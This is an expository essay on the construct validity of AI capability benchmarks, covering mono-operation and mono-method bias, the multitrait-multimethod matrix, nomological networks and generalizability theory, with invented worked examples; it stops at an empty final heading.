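# Construct validity of AI capability benchmarks: how many tasks, prompt formats and instances support a capability claim

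## From a benchmark score to a claim about a capability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports a claim about something nobody can observe directly, such as a pupil's intelligence or a computer system's ability to reason. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for questionnaires and mental tests. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence have since adopted it because they face a similar problem. They want to know whether a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can reason or write dependable software, but they have to infer this from its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

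People often skip that decision. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a model with a high score on some mathematics problems counts as having mathematical ability. Kearns adds that users and policymakers have little interest in any particular benchmark but care whether the system can do mathematics, since they may want it to file taxes or teach children.

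Suppose a developer gives a new language model 1,000 arithmetic word problems like those in school textbooks. In one, a baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many after lunch, and the model has to work out how many she sells that day. Each problem comes with four possible answers, labelled A to D, and the model has to reply with one letter. It gives the right letter 735 times, and the developer announces that the model "can reason mathematically".

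The count is a fact about 1,000 problems. The announcement covers any mathematical problem that anyone might put to the model, in whatever form.

### Construct, operation, task, instance, format

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one.

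Psychologists call the phenomenon a construct, which is something a test is meant to measure but that cannot be observed directly. In the developer's announcement, the construct is mathematical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook. If the developer had said only that the model picks the right answer to about 73% of such word problems, the claim would have been about a criterion.

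An operation is one concrete way of measuring a construct. The developer used a single operation, word problems with four options and one point for each correct letter. A task is a kind of problem, here solving arithmetic word problems; proving a theorem or finding the mistake in someone else's working would be different tasks. An instance, which many papers call an "item", is one problem within a task, such as the one about the baker. The format is how an instance is presented and answered, including the wording of the instruction, the layout, any solved examples shown beforehand, and whether the model chooses a letter or writes out a number. The developer used 1,000 instances but only one task and one format.

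Construct validity here is the degree to which 735 correct letters support the claim that the model can reason mathematically. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, an article that shaped how testers now use the word, argues that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. The same view underlies the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly. So nobody can say whether the developer's benchmark is valid until someone states what the score is supposed to show.

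Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They consider it reasonable to infer from its score that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured, so concluding that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert would need more. They also warn against discarding a score because it doesn't support an ambitious claim, since it may still support a modest one.

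### Four inferences in one announcement

The developer's claim depends on four separate inferences. (It also depends on correct scoring. If the answer key has errors, the trouble starts before any inference does.)

The least ambitious inference is from a model's score on some instances of a task to its performance on other instances of the same task. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this "generalization" and treat it as ordinary statistical estimation. The model got 265 of 1,000 problems wrong, so its error rate on those problems was 0.265. The developer wants to know the expected error, which is the average over the whole population of problems from which those 1,000 came. The observed error rate can be used to estimate it if the test problems are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), are drawn independently from one population,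 and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient.

If the conditions hold, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.735 × 0.265 / 1,000, or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70.8% to 76.2%. That is precise enough for many purposes, but the interval applies only to the population of problems that the set represents. School textbooks tend to use numbers that pupils can handle on paper, so that population may not include seven-digit sums. Bean and colleagues make the same point about a contest that bans calculators, whose problems would be a poor guide to performance on larger numbers.

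The claim also extends to other formats. Someone who can reason about the baker's loaves should reach 42 whether or not the answer appears among four options, and whichever letter stands beside it. A teacher would usually take this for granted with a human pupil. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that evaluators have inherited such assumptions from the testing of people, and that AI models do not behave as those assumptions require. The developer's results cannot show whether the claim holds in other formats, because all 1,000 answers came from the same one. The confidence interval cannot show this either, since it describes only what would happen with more problems in that format.

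A capability claim also covers other tasks that call on the same capability. Mathematical reasoning, for example, includes algebra, geometry, proof and arguably the ability to notice that a problem has no solution. Freiesleben and Zezulka split the generalization to such tasks into two steps. Extrapolation goes from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks, and the evidence for it is mainly empirical results on those benchmarks. (A change of format would also count as extrapolation, but is worth treating separately because the format can change while the mathematics stays the same.) Conceptualization goes from the benchmarks to the theoretical task itself, and the evidence for it is mainly argument that the problems capture what is essential to mathematical reasoning and that the scoring rule reflects success at it. A developer with high scores on ten more mathematics benchmarks would still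 need to make that argument.

The last inference is to real-world use. Suppose a school buys a tutoring application built on the model. The application adds its own instructions and perhaps a calculator, pupils type questions that no textbook author would write, and success now means that the pupils learn something. Here, as Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separate evidence for two consecutive steps of an argument does not automatically support the two steps together, because what one study shows may not be what the other assumes.

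The school might run a careful trial and find that the application, with a teacher checking its answers, helps its eleven-year-olds. The developer might separately show that the 73.5% score holds on new textbook problems. Both findings can be sound, but the trial tests the benefit to pupils directly and does not show how that benefit relates to the benchmark score. If a newer model then scores 80% on the word problems, neither study gives the school grounds to expect that pupils will learn more from it.

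### Why more of the same problems would not settle it

Testing the model on more problems may do little to resolve doubts about the announcement. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Both hypotheses fit every emerald examined before that date, but they make different predictions about the next one.

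Ordinary descriptions of a model are less odd than grue, but they can compete in the same way. The model may reason mathematically, it may solve arithmetic word problems and little else, or it may be good at picking the likeliest of four answers when a question resembles a familiar school exercise. All three descriptions fit the 735 correct letters. If the developer ran 10,000 textbook problems instead of 1,000, the margin of error would shrink to less than one percentage point either way, but all three would still fit. To separate them, the developer needs problems for which they imply different results, such as a short proof, or the same arithmetic without answer options. So the variety of the evidence matters as well as its quantity, and the kind of variety that matters depends on which rival description a critic finds plausible.

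### Reliability

Before interpreting a score, an evaluator will want to know whether repeating the measurement would give the same result. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. They stress that no single definition of a replication is correct, so the investigator has to choose one that suits the intended use of the scores.

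The developer could run the same 1,000 problems through the model a second time. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the number of correct answers might come out at 728 or 741. The developer could also draw 1,000 new problems from the same textbooks, or keep the problems and reword the instruction. Each of these is a kind of replication, and a score might be steady under one and erratic under another. A claim that the benchmark is reliable is therefore incomplete without a statement of what varied. Lee and Harris give the example of an investigator who cares about consistency across different questions and different days, but reports a reliability coefficient from a single sitting. That coefficient leaves out day-to-day variation, so it will probably overstate the reliability the investigator wanted to measure.

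An unreliable score supports very little, and even a reliable one may be invalid. Testers often express reliability as the share of the variance in scores (how widely they spread) that comes from stable differences between test takers. Suppose the developer tests fifty models, and differences in mathematical reasoning contribute 60 units of variance while random variation from run to run contributes 20. Reliability is then 60 / (60 + 20), or 0.75.

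Now suppose the models also differ in how well they eliminate implausible answer options, a stable skill unrelated to their reasoning, and that this adds another 40 units of variance. Reliability rises to 100 / 120, or 0.83, but the share of the variance that reflects mathematical reasoning drops from three quarters to a half. Lee and Harris similarly point out that bias in proficiency estimates can reduce validity without affecting reliability, and that if the variance of the bias enters the reliability coefficient at all, it raises the coefficient.

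*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' requests with AI models, works through such a case with simulated data. Its simulated AI raters favour longer responses. The usual consistency checks do not detect this bias because every repeated measurement shares it. The tutorial detects it only by comparing the AI scores with human scores and testing whether the gap between them grows with response length.

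### Construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance

Messick names two main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where a test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. The developer's benchmark contains no geometry, for instance, so a model could score 735 and still be very bad at geometry.

Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the construct. The four answer options are an obvious source. A program that guessed at random would get about 250 of the 1,000 problems right. A model that could solve 647 of the problems and guessed at random on the other 353 would get about 88 of those right, for a score of about 735. A model that first ruled out absurd answers, such as a negative number of loaves, would score even higher with the same knowledge of arithmetic. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant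 easiness, a term that also covers test material that some test takers already know.

A score can also understate what a model can do. A model might work out that the baker sells 42 loaves, reply "42" when the scoring program accepts only "C", and lose the point. This is called construct-irrelevant difficulty, and it matters especially when the claim is that a model *cannot* do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it, and a low score may reflect a failure of performance alone. To check for this, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

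Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". For example, a model may lose points on a math word problem because it misunderstands an unusual word. That error is irrelevant to a claim about mathematical reasoning, but it matters if the claim is that the model can help with homework, which includes reading the question. The developer has to say what the construct includes before anyone can separate relevant from irrelevant variance.

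The two threats also call for different remedies. Adding geometry problems would broaden the benchmark, but if those problems also came with four options, a model skilled at eliminating wrong options would keep its advantage. The methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell named the two threats mono-operation bias, where a construct rests on a single operation, and mono-method bias, where several operations share one method.

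The developer can respond by claiming less. "The model picks the right answer to about 73% of textbook arithmetic word problems when it has four to choose from" needs hardly any evidence beyond the score, but it would interest few customers. Keeping the larger claim requires different evidence, which costs money to collect. With a budget of 1,000 answers, the developer could spend all of them on one task in one format, or could take four tasks, put each into five formats and use 50 instances of each combination. The first design gives a more precise estimate, but only of performance on that task in that format. How many tasks, formats and instances the developer needs, and how much they must differ, depends on the claim that the score has to support.

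## Mono-operation bias and related threats to construct validity

Mono-operation bias occurs when a researcher uses one operation to represent a whole construct. The researcher then faces both construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Cook and Campbell listed the threat in a 1979 textbook on experiments outside the laboratory, but the reasoning comes from psychologists in the 1950s who were trying to establish what their tests measured.

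### Why one operation leaves the construct in doubt

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the researcher says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students might sweat at the same news.

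Cronbach and Meehl therefore add other kinds of evidence. In their example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.55 with how much a student's thinking is disrupted by painful electric shocks. The scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation for them.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that data from a single operation always fit a huge number of interpretations. They compare the researcher to someone looking with one eye, from a fixed point, into a distorted room that psychologists use to create illusions. Rooms of many different shapes would produce the same image on the retina, and a second viewpoint would rule out most of them. Campbell and Fiske ask testers to use at least two operations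 for each concept, as different from each other as possible, and to let what these distinctively have in common represent the concept. The physicist Percy Bridgman had held instead that two sets of operations define two concepts, which should strictly have two names.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), the successor to the 1979 textbook, explains that the operations have to differ because every measurement has theoretical assumptions built into it. An observation becomes more like a fact when it recurs across operations that do not all share the same assumptions.

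Suppose the developer with 1,000 arithmetic word problems buys a second set from another textbook publisher, and the model does equally well on it. In both sets the answer depends on every number in the question, because textbook authors usually write problems that way. A model that combines all the numbers in a plausible way would do well on both sets, so the agreement is weak evidence of reasoning. A better second set would include questions with irrelevant numbers, such as the baker's age or the price of flour.

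Campbell and Fiske accept that independence comes in degrees, with reliability and validity at the two ends of one scale. Agreement between two measures shows reliability if they are as similar as possible and validity if they are as different as possible. If the developer splits the word problems in half and compares the scores, that is close to a pure test of reliability. Comparing scores on word problems and written proofs is much closer to a test of validity.

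Nobody has a complete list of mathematics tasks from which to draw a random sample. Shadish and colleagues note that experimenters rarely sample their measures at random either. One alternative they describe is to deliberately choose instances that vary on the dimensions that seem important. They concede that no statistical theory justifies formal generalization from such a sample. The benchmark developer therefore has to argue for the choice of tasks, and a critic can always propose a dimension the developer overlooked.

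### Ten benchmarks that share a method

Suppose a developer assembles ten mathematics benchmarks covering algebra, geometry, probability and other topics, all of them multiple choice. Using ten benchmarks deals with mono-operation bias, but the shared format leaves mono-method bias, because the scores don't distinguish mathematical reasoning from skill at using answer options.

The two terms are not always used in this way. *Threats to Construct Validity*, Trochim's summary of the 1979 list, applies mono-operation bias only to the treatment in an experiment, such as a rehabilitation programme, and mono-method bias only to the measures. Benchmarks usually have no treatment to vary, so it is more useful to ask separately how many operations there are and whether they share a method.

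A calculation with invented figures shows why the shared method matters. Suppose the variance in models' scores on each benchmark has three independent sources: differences in mathematical reasoning contribute 30 units, skill with answer options another 30, and the peculiarities of that benchmark 40. Reasoning then accounts for 30% of the variance on any one benchmark. When the developer averages all ten, the peculiarities tend to cancel and their contribution drops to 4 units. The skill with answer options does not cancel, because it is the same skill each time. Reasoning now accounts for 30 of 64 units, or 47%, and adding more benchmarks of this kind could not raise its share above 50%.

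Suppose the developer now converts five of the ten benchmarks to free response. If skill with free response also contributes 30 units of variance but is unrelated to skill with multiple choice, the variance due to format falls by half, to 15 units, and reasoning accounts for 30 of the 49 total units, or 61%. Changing the format of five benchmarks therefore increases reasoning's share of the variance more than adding a thousand benchmarks in the old format would.

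A benchmark's method includes more than its format. When testers cannot find fully independent methods, Campbell and Fiske advise varying the materials, the setting, the people who supply the observations, and the scoring procedure. Ten free-response benchmarks graded by the same AI model would still share a method, since any bias toward long answers in its grading would affect every score.

### Other threats that apply to benchmarks

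The threats below can affect a benchmark as easily as a psychological test. Several others in Trochim's summary concern the behaviour of human subjects, such as guessing what the experimenter hopes to find.

A construct is poorly defined when a researcher builds a measure without having worked out what it should measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on other people while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. "Coding ability" can cause the same disagreement. One evaluator may mean writing a short function from a description, while another may include finding and repairing a fault in a large, unfamiliar program without breaking anything else. A benchmark of short exercises could satisfy the first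 evaluator, but adding more of them would never satisfy the second. Trochim recommends thinking the concept through beforehand and having experts criticize the proposed measure.

**Confounding of constructs.** Campbell and Fiske observe that a measurement procedure usually involves several constructs at once. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model can find information in a long document by giving it a famous novel and asking questions about the plot. A model that learned the plot in training can answer without using the document. The evaluator can check for this by asking the same questions without providing the novel.

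Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on how much of a test's variance reflects the intended construct. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40 squared, or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant part is 0.60 squared, or 36%. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variance. The range is wide, but they hoped that further studies would narrow it.

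**Confusing a construct with one level of it.** In Trochim's example, a trial gives every cancer patient the same dose of a drug and finds no effect. The researchers may conclude that the drug does not work, when they have only shown that this dose does not. Similarly, a benchmark might ask models to plan delivery routes with four stops. A score of 90% would be evidence that a model can plan four-stop routes, but the general claim that it can plan routes would also need tests with more stops, such as ten and forty. Conversely, if every route had forty stops and every model failed, it would be wrong to conclude that the models could not plan.

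**Restricted generalizability across constructs** is a threat when an evaluator compares a model before and after a change. A treatment can relieve the symptom researchers measured while causing harm they did not measure. Similarly, new training may raise a model's score on a mathematics benchmark but make its summaries worse, and a developer who tested only mathematics would report an improved model.

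### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Cronbach and Meehl provided a theory of construct validity but no set procedure for establishing it. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, presents Campbell and Fiske's matrix as an attempt to supply a practical one. The matrix treats every test as a combination of a trait, which is what the tester wants to measure, and a method. To separate their effects, researchers must measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

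The researcher then looks for convergent validity, which means that different measures of the same trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. An arithmetic test that ranked models exactly as a reading test did would be a poor test of arithmetic in particular, even if it agreed well with other arithmetic tests.

An evaluator might give fifty models four tests: arithmetic and reading, each in multiple-choice and free-response format. The correlations across models might be as follows, with reliabilities in brackets. All figures are invented.

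| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, free response | Reading, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.95) | | | |
| Reading, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.95) | | |
| Arithmetic, free response | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.95) | |
| Reading, free response | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.95) |

The two arithmetic tests correlate 0.45, which shows some convergence, but arithmetic and reading correlate 0.70 when they share a format. A model's multiple-choice reading score therefore predicts its multiple-choice arithmetic score better than its score on arithmetic without options does.

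If each score is a sum of independent parts, we can also use the table to estimate how much each influence contributes. Tests that differ in both capability and format still correlate 0.20, so something common to all four tests accounts for 20% of the variance. Sharing a capability raises the correlation to 0.45, so the particular capability accounts for another 25%. Sharing a format raises it from 0.20 to 0.70, so format accounts for 50%. The remaining 5% is random. Format therefore contributes twice as much as the particular capability, arithmetic or reading. Even if the common 20% were all due to general ability, capability would account for 45% in total, still less than format.

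Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements. Correlations between measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero, and they should exceed correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. The invented data meet both requirements, with a same-trait correlation of 0.45 and a correlation of 0.20 when neither is shared. Same-trait correlations should ideally also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method, but in these data the latter are higher, at 0.70. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, which can only be checked with more than two traits.

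Many of the studies that Campbell and Fiske collected failed the third requirement. In one, Burwen and Campbell measured attitudes towards fathers and bosses, both by interview and with a checklist of descriptive words. In the interviews the two attitudes correlated 0.64, which on its own might have seemed to confirm that people have a general attitude towards authority. But the interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated −0.10. An evaluator could make the same mistake by taking a high correlation between two multiple-choice benchmarks, one in law and one in medicine, as evidence of "professional reasoning".

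This example needs some caution because the checklist's reliability was only 0.24 for fathers and 0.34 for bosses, and a noisy test cannot correlate strongly with anything. Campbell and Fiske warn that low reliability can make the effect of the method look larger than it is. Every test in the invented table has a reliability of 0.95, so noise is not the explanation there, but an evaluator using real benchmarks has to check whether it is.

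The choice of models also affects the correlations. Campbell and Fiske note that correlations shrink when the people tested are too alike. A group of models that ranges from very small to very large could instead make all the correlations high, because the large models do better at almost everything. Factor analyses of benchmark scores have the same weakness because they start from the same kind of correlations.

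Convergence is also easier to establish than discrimination. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a minimum for convergence, but point out that nobody can show that a trait differs from all other traits. The evaluator with the four tests could at best show that arithmetic differs from reading, and would need another test to check whether arithmetic differs from the ability to remember worked solutions.

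### What makes two tasks operations of one construct

Using the matrix requires knowing which tests measure the same construct. This is easy enough to judge for sums with and without answer options. It is harder to say whether solving word problems and finding the mistake in a proof are two operations of mathematical reasoning or measure different constructs.

Cronbach and Meehl explain how different operations can measure the same construct by using a nomological network, a system of laws that relate constructs to one another and to things that people can observe. Two very different operations measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same construct, so nobody has to compare them directly. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although the ways of measuring the two do not overlap, because the theory of heat connects them. How far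 to trust such a connection depends on the evidence for that part of the network, and Cronbach and Meehl admitted that the networks available to psychologists were crude and only half explicit.

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that evaluators of language models should draw up a nomological network before they design any benchmark. The paper uses reasoning as its example and takes its network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is one of the broad capabilities, and the tasks under it include continuing a number sequence, solving a logical syllogism and planning a multi-step search.

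The evaluator then builds a benchmark for each task. Its problems should represent the task, and its scores should agree with those from other benchmarks of the same task. If people will use the scores to choose a model for a job, the scores should also predict performance in that job. A weighted average of the task scores gives a score for reasoning. Finally, the evaluator computes these scores for all the models on a leaderboard and checks whether the correlations match the theory. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, but not with emotional intelligence.

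On this account, word problems and proof-checking are operations of one construct if a theory places both under it and the scores support the theory. When the scores don't, it is unclear whether the benchmarks or the theory is at fault. Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because the field is still learning how to design them.

Correlations can match a theory's predictions merely because of how the traits were measured. Campbell and Fiske describe a theory on which trait A should correlate with trait B but not with trait C. If the researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behavior, the prediction may come true only because A and B share a method. Similarly, an evaluator who tested reasoning and working memory by multiple choice, and emotional intelligence in open conversation, could get the expected pattern only because the first two tests share a format.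 So the nomological network does not replace the multitrait-multimethod matrix, and the evaluator still has to vary the format within each capability.

Argument-based validity, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed for educational tests, starts from the claim instead of the construct. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it into a repeatable procedure for benchmarks. Evaluators state the intended inference precisely, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to fit the evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of such an argument to a bridge with several spans, which can fail if one span fails, even if the others hold. Evaluators should therefore focus on the weakest condition.

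Freiesleben and Zezulka try this on ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers had long treated progress on it as progress in image classification generally. When a team led by Benjamin Recht built a new test set following the original procedure, the models' accuracy fell by about 11% to 14%, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores poorly predict how accurate a model will be on other images, but are much better at predicting which of two models will be more accurate.

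Whether two benchmarks can stand in for each other thus depends on the claim. The two ImageNet test sets are good substitutes for ranking models but poor ones for estimating accuracy. Similarly, an evaluator who tests word problems but not proof-checking misses part of the construct if the claim is that a model can mark mathematics homework, because finding mistakes is central to marking. The omission hardly matters if the claim is that the model can add up invoices.

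The two accounts are closer than they look. Freiesleben objects that Kane's approach gives little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means, but Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise say that a claim about a latent capability needs a theory of that capability and its relationship to others, as well as test data that represent what the theory connects to it. A developer who claims only that a model does well on certain named tasks needs only the argument, but using a word that covers more than those tasks also requires the theory.

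### Constructs that come from human psychology

The most obvious objection to a network such as Cattell–Horn–Carroll is that it describes people. Language models may have nothing that corresponds to human reasoning or working memory, and abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in models.

Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning in this sense, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Some researchers hope to find capabilities among a model's internal components. Freiesleben replies that the mechanisms identified so far mostly concern narrow matters, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and are far from showing where reasoning is.

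Freiesleben drops the requirement that the construct exist inside the model. On this view, a capability term is justified if it helps people describe and predict what a model does. Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however strong they are. Freiesleben accepts that they cannot prove a causal structure, but argues that any such structure would produce correlations, so a failure to match them counts against a network on either view.

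Freiesleben also defends starting from human theories, arguing that users will understand "reasoning" as they do when they talk about people. A technical definition should stay close to that meaning, and researchers can revise the network as results come in. This is a good reason to start there, but it also limits how far researchers can revise the network. People assume that someone who can solve olympiad problems can also add up a restaurant bill. If a model's abilities are not related in that way, a revised network may describe the model accurately while the word "reasoning" still misleads users.

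Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with other critics that researchers should not simply give language models tests designed for humans. The questions may have appeared in the training data, in which case the score partly reflects memory. They want to borrow the methodology instead, including the checks for convergent and discriminant validity.

Psychologists have not always followed that methodology themselves. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used nomological networks to quantify construct validity, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Freiesleben points out that AI evaluators have an advantage here, because it is hard to get the same people to take tests of many different constructs but easy to run another benchmark on the same model.

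Evaluators can therefore test part of the objection empirically. When two measures of a trait fail to agree, Campbell and Fiske advise considering whether both methods are inadequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. If scores on word problems and proof-checking failed to converge across many models, in several formats and with reliable tests, the last explanation would be the most likely. Evaluators would then do better to report two capabilities than to average the scores and call the result mathematical reasoning.

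## How tasks, formats and instances each add uncertainty to a score

When an evaluator averages a model's results over several tasks, the usual margin of error accounts only for the choice of instances. The average would also have been different if the evaluator had picked other tasks or worded the instructions another way. Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much each of these choices affects the score. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and educational testers have long used it to plan essay tests and practical examinations. AI evaluators have begun to use it more recently.

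### The method, shown on a writing test

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains the steps with an imaginary investigator called Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write.

Smith first decides to measure each person's writing proficiency. She then lists the conditions that could vary without changing what she measures. Any of a large number of essay topics or raters would do. Brennan calls a set of similar conditions a facet, so Smith has a topic facet and a rater facet. She decides what belongs in each facet. If she accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, her results may be of little interest to someone who wants schoolteachers to do the marking.

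Next, Smith runs a generalizability study, in which a sample of people all write on the same topics and the same raters mark every essay. She can then split the variance of the marks into components. In Brennan's example, differences between people contribute 0.25, differences in the difficulty of the topics 0.06, and differences in the strictness of the raters 0.02. The person-by-topic interaction contributes another 0.15. It arises because one person may write better about travel and another better about politics. The person-by-rater interaction contributes 0.04, the topic-by-rater interaction contributes zero, and everything else comes to 0.12.

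The estimates come from analysis of variance. In an exercise that accompanies the module, 100 people write on five topics and six raters mark each essay. The mean square for person-by-topic variation (a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of independent ones) is 1.60, and the residual mean square is 0.16. If people ranked in the same order on every topic, the two figures would be about equal, because only residual noise would be left. The difference is 1.44. Each deviation is counted six times, once for each rater, so dividing the difference by six gives the person-by-topic variance component, 0.24.

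The last step is a decision study, which predicts how precise a test would be with other numbers of topics and raters. Smith divides each component by the number of conditions she plans to average over. With three topics and two raters, her person-by-topic component of 0.15 becomes 0.05. The residual of 0.12 involves both topics and raters, so she divides it by six and gets 0.02. The divided components, excluding the 0.25 for people, add up to an error variance of 0.12, or a standard error of 0.35 points. If she only wants to rank the writers, she can leave out the difficulty of the topics and the strictness of the raters, since they affect everyone equally, and the standard error falls to 0.30.

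Testers often summarize the result in a generalizability coefficient, a form of the reliability ratio described earlier. The coefficient for ranking people in Smith's design is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. A second investigator, Sam Jones, plans to use the same three topics every time and has no interest in others, so he treats the topics as fixed and counts skill at those three as part of what he measures. His coefficient from the same data is 0.88, but he cannot say how well anyone would write on a fourth topic.

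Scores on real examinations can depend heavily on the choice of task. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) discusses a Californian science assessment in which students moved between five stations, with tasks such as identifying a rock and testing lake water to find out why fish were dying. The variance component for differences between students was 0.298, but the student-by-task component was 0.493, so students who did well at one station often did worse than their classmates at another. Raters added little variance, and with one rater the assessment would have needed nine tasks to reach a coefficient of 0.80. Brennan reports large person-by-task components in almost all published assessments of this kind.

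### Dividing 1,000 answers among tasks, formats and instances

Suppose the developer with the 1,000 word problems now wants to know the model's average accuracy over a large population of mathematics tasks, in all the formats that users might choose. The new test has T tasks, F formats and I instances of each task, and it puts every instance into every format. The error variance of the score is then

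task/T + format/F + task-by-format/(T × F) + instance/(T × I) + residual/(T × F × I)

where each word stands for the corresponding variance component. With only one model in the test, the task component covers both how hard each task is for models in general and how well it suits this one.

The variance components in this example are invented. The task component is 0.02, so the model's accuracy varies across tasks with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, the square root of 0.02. The format component is 0.001, a standard deviation of about 3 points. The task-by-format component is 0.004 and allows for formats that help on some tasks and hurt on others. The instance component is 0.12, which is large because the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others. The residual of 0.05 covers random variation between runs and any tendency of particular problems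 to suit particular formats. The five components add up to 0.195, the variance of a single answer with a 73.5% chance of being right.

The table applies the formula to four ways of spending 1,000 answers, with an adjustment for the last.

| Design | Task | Format | Task-by-format | Instance | Residual | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 format, 1,000 instances | 0.02000 | 0.00100 | 0.00400 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | 15.9 |
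| 20 tasks, 1 format, 50 instances each | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00020 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | 4.9 |
| 20 tasks, 5 formats, 10 instances each, every instance in every format | 0.00100 | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 0.00060 | 0.00005 | 4.3 |
| 20 tasks, 5 formats, 50 instances each, every instance in one format only | 0.00100 | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 0.00012 | 0.00005 | 3.8 |

With one task and one format, the standard error is 15.9 points for a claim about mathematics tasks in general. Evaluators would usually report 1.4 points for 735 correct answers out of 1,000, which is correct for a claim about more word problems in the same format. Ten times as many word problems would reduce the larger figure only to 15.8. With a standard error of 15.9 points, a 95% interval around 73.5% would run from about 42% to past 100%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the simple formula is unreliable here, but the score is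 still clearly an imprecise estimate of the average over tasks.

Using twenty tasks cuts the standard error to 4.9 points without collecting more answers. The format and its interaction with the tasks make up less than 3% of the variance of a single answer, but they account for half of the remaining error variance because the design never averages over formats.

Using five formats reduces the standard error further, to 4.3 points. But asking every instance in all five formats leaves only 200 different instances, so the instance component of the error rises fivefold. The developer can avoid this by keeping 50 instances per task and asking a different ten in each format. Each instance then appears once, the instance component is again divided by 1,000, and the standard error falls to 3.8 points.

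Brennan's writing test contains a similar case. If each of three topics has its own pair of raters, the test uses six raters instead of two, and the error variance for ranking people falls from 0.09 to 0.077. However, this design doesn't show how the other raters would score the same essay. Brennan therefore prefers to have every rater mark everything in the initial study, which estimates the variance components. A developer could likewise first test a modest number of instances in every format to estimate the components, then split the instances among formats in the main test.

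### Why a single task cannot show its own effect

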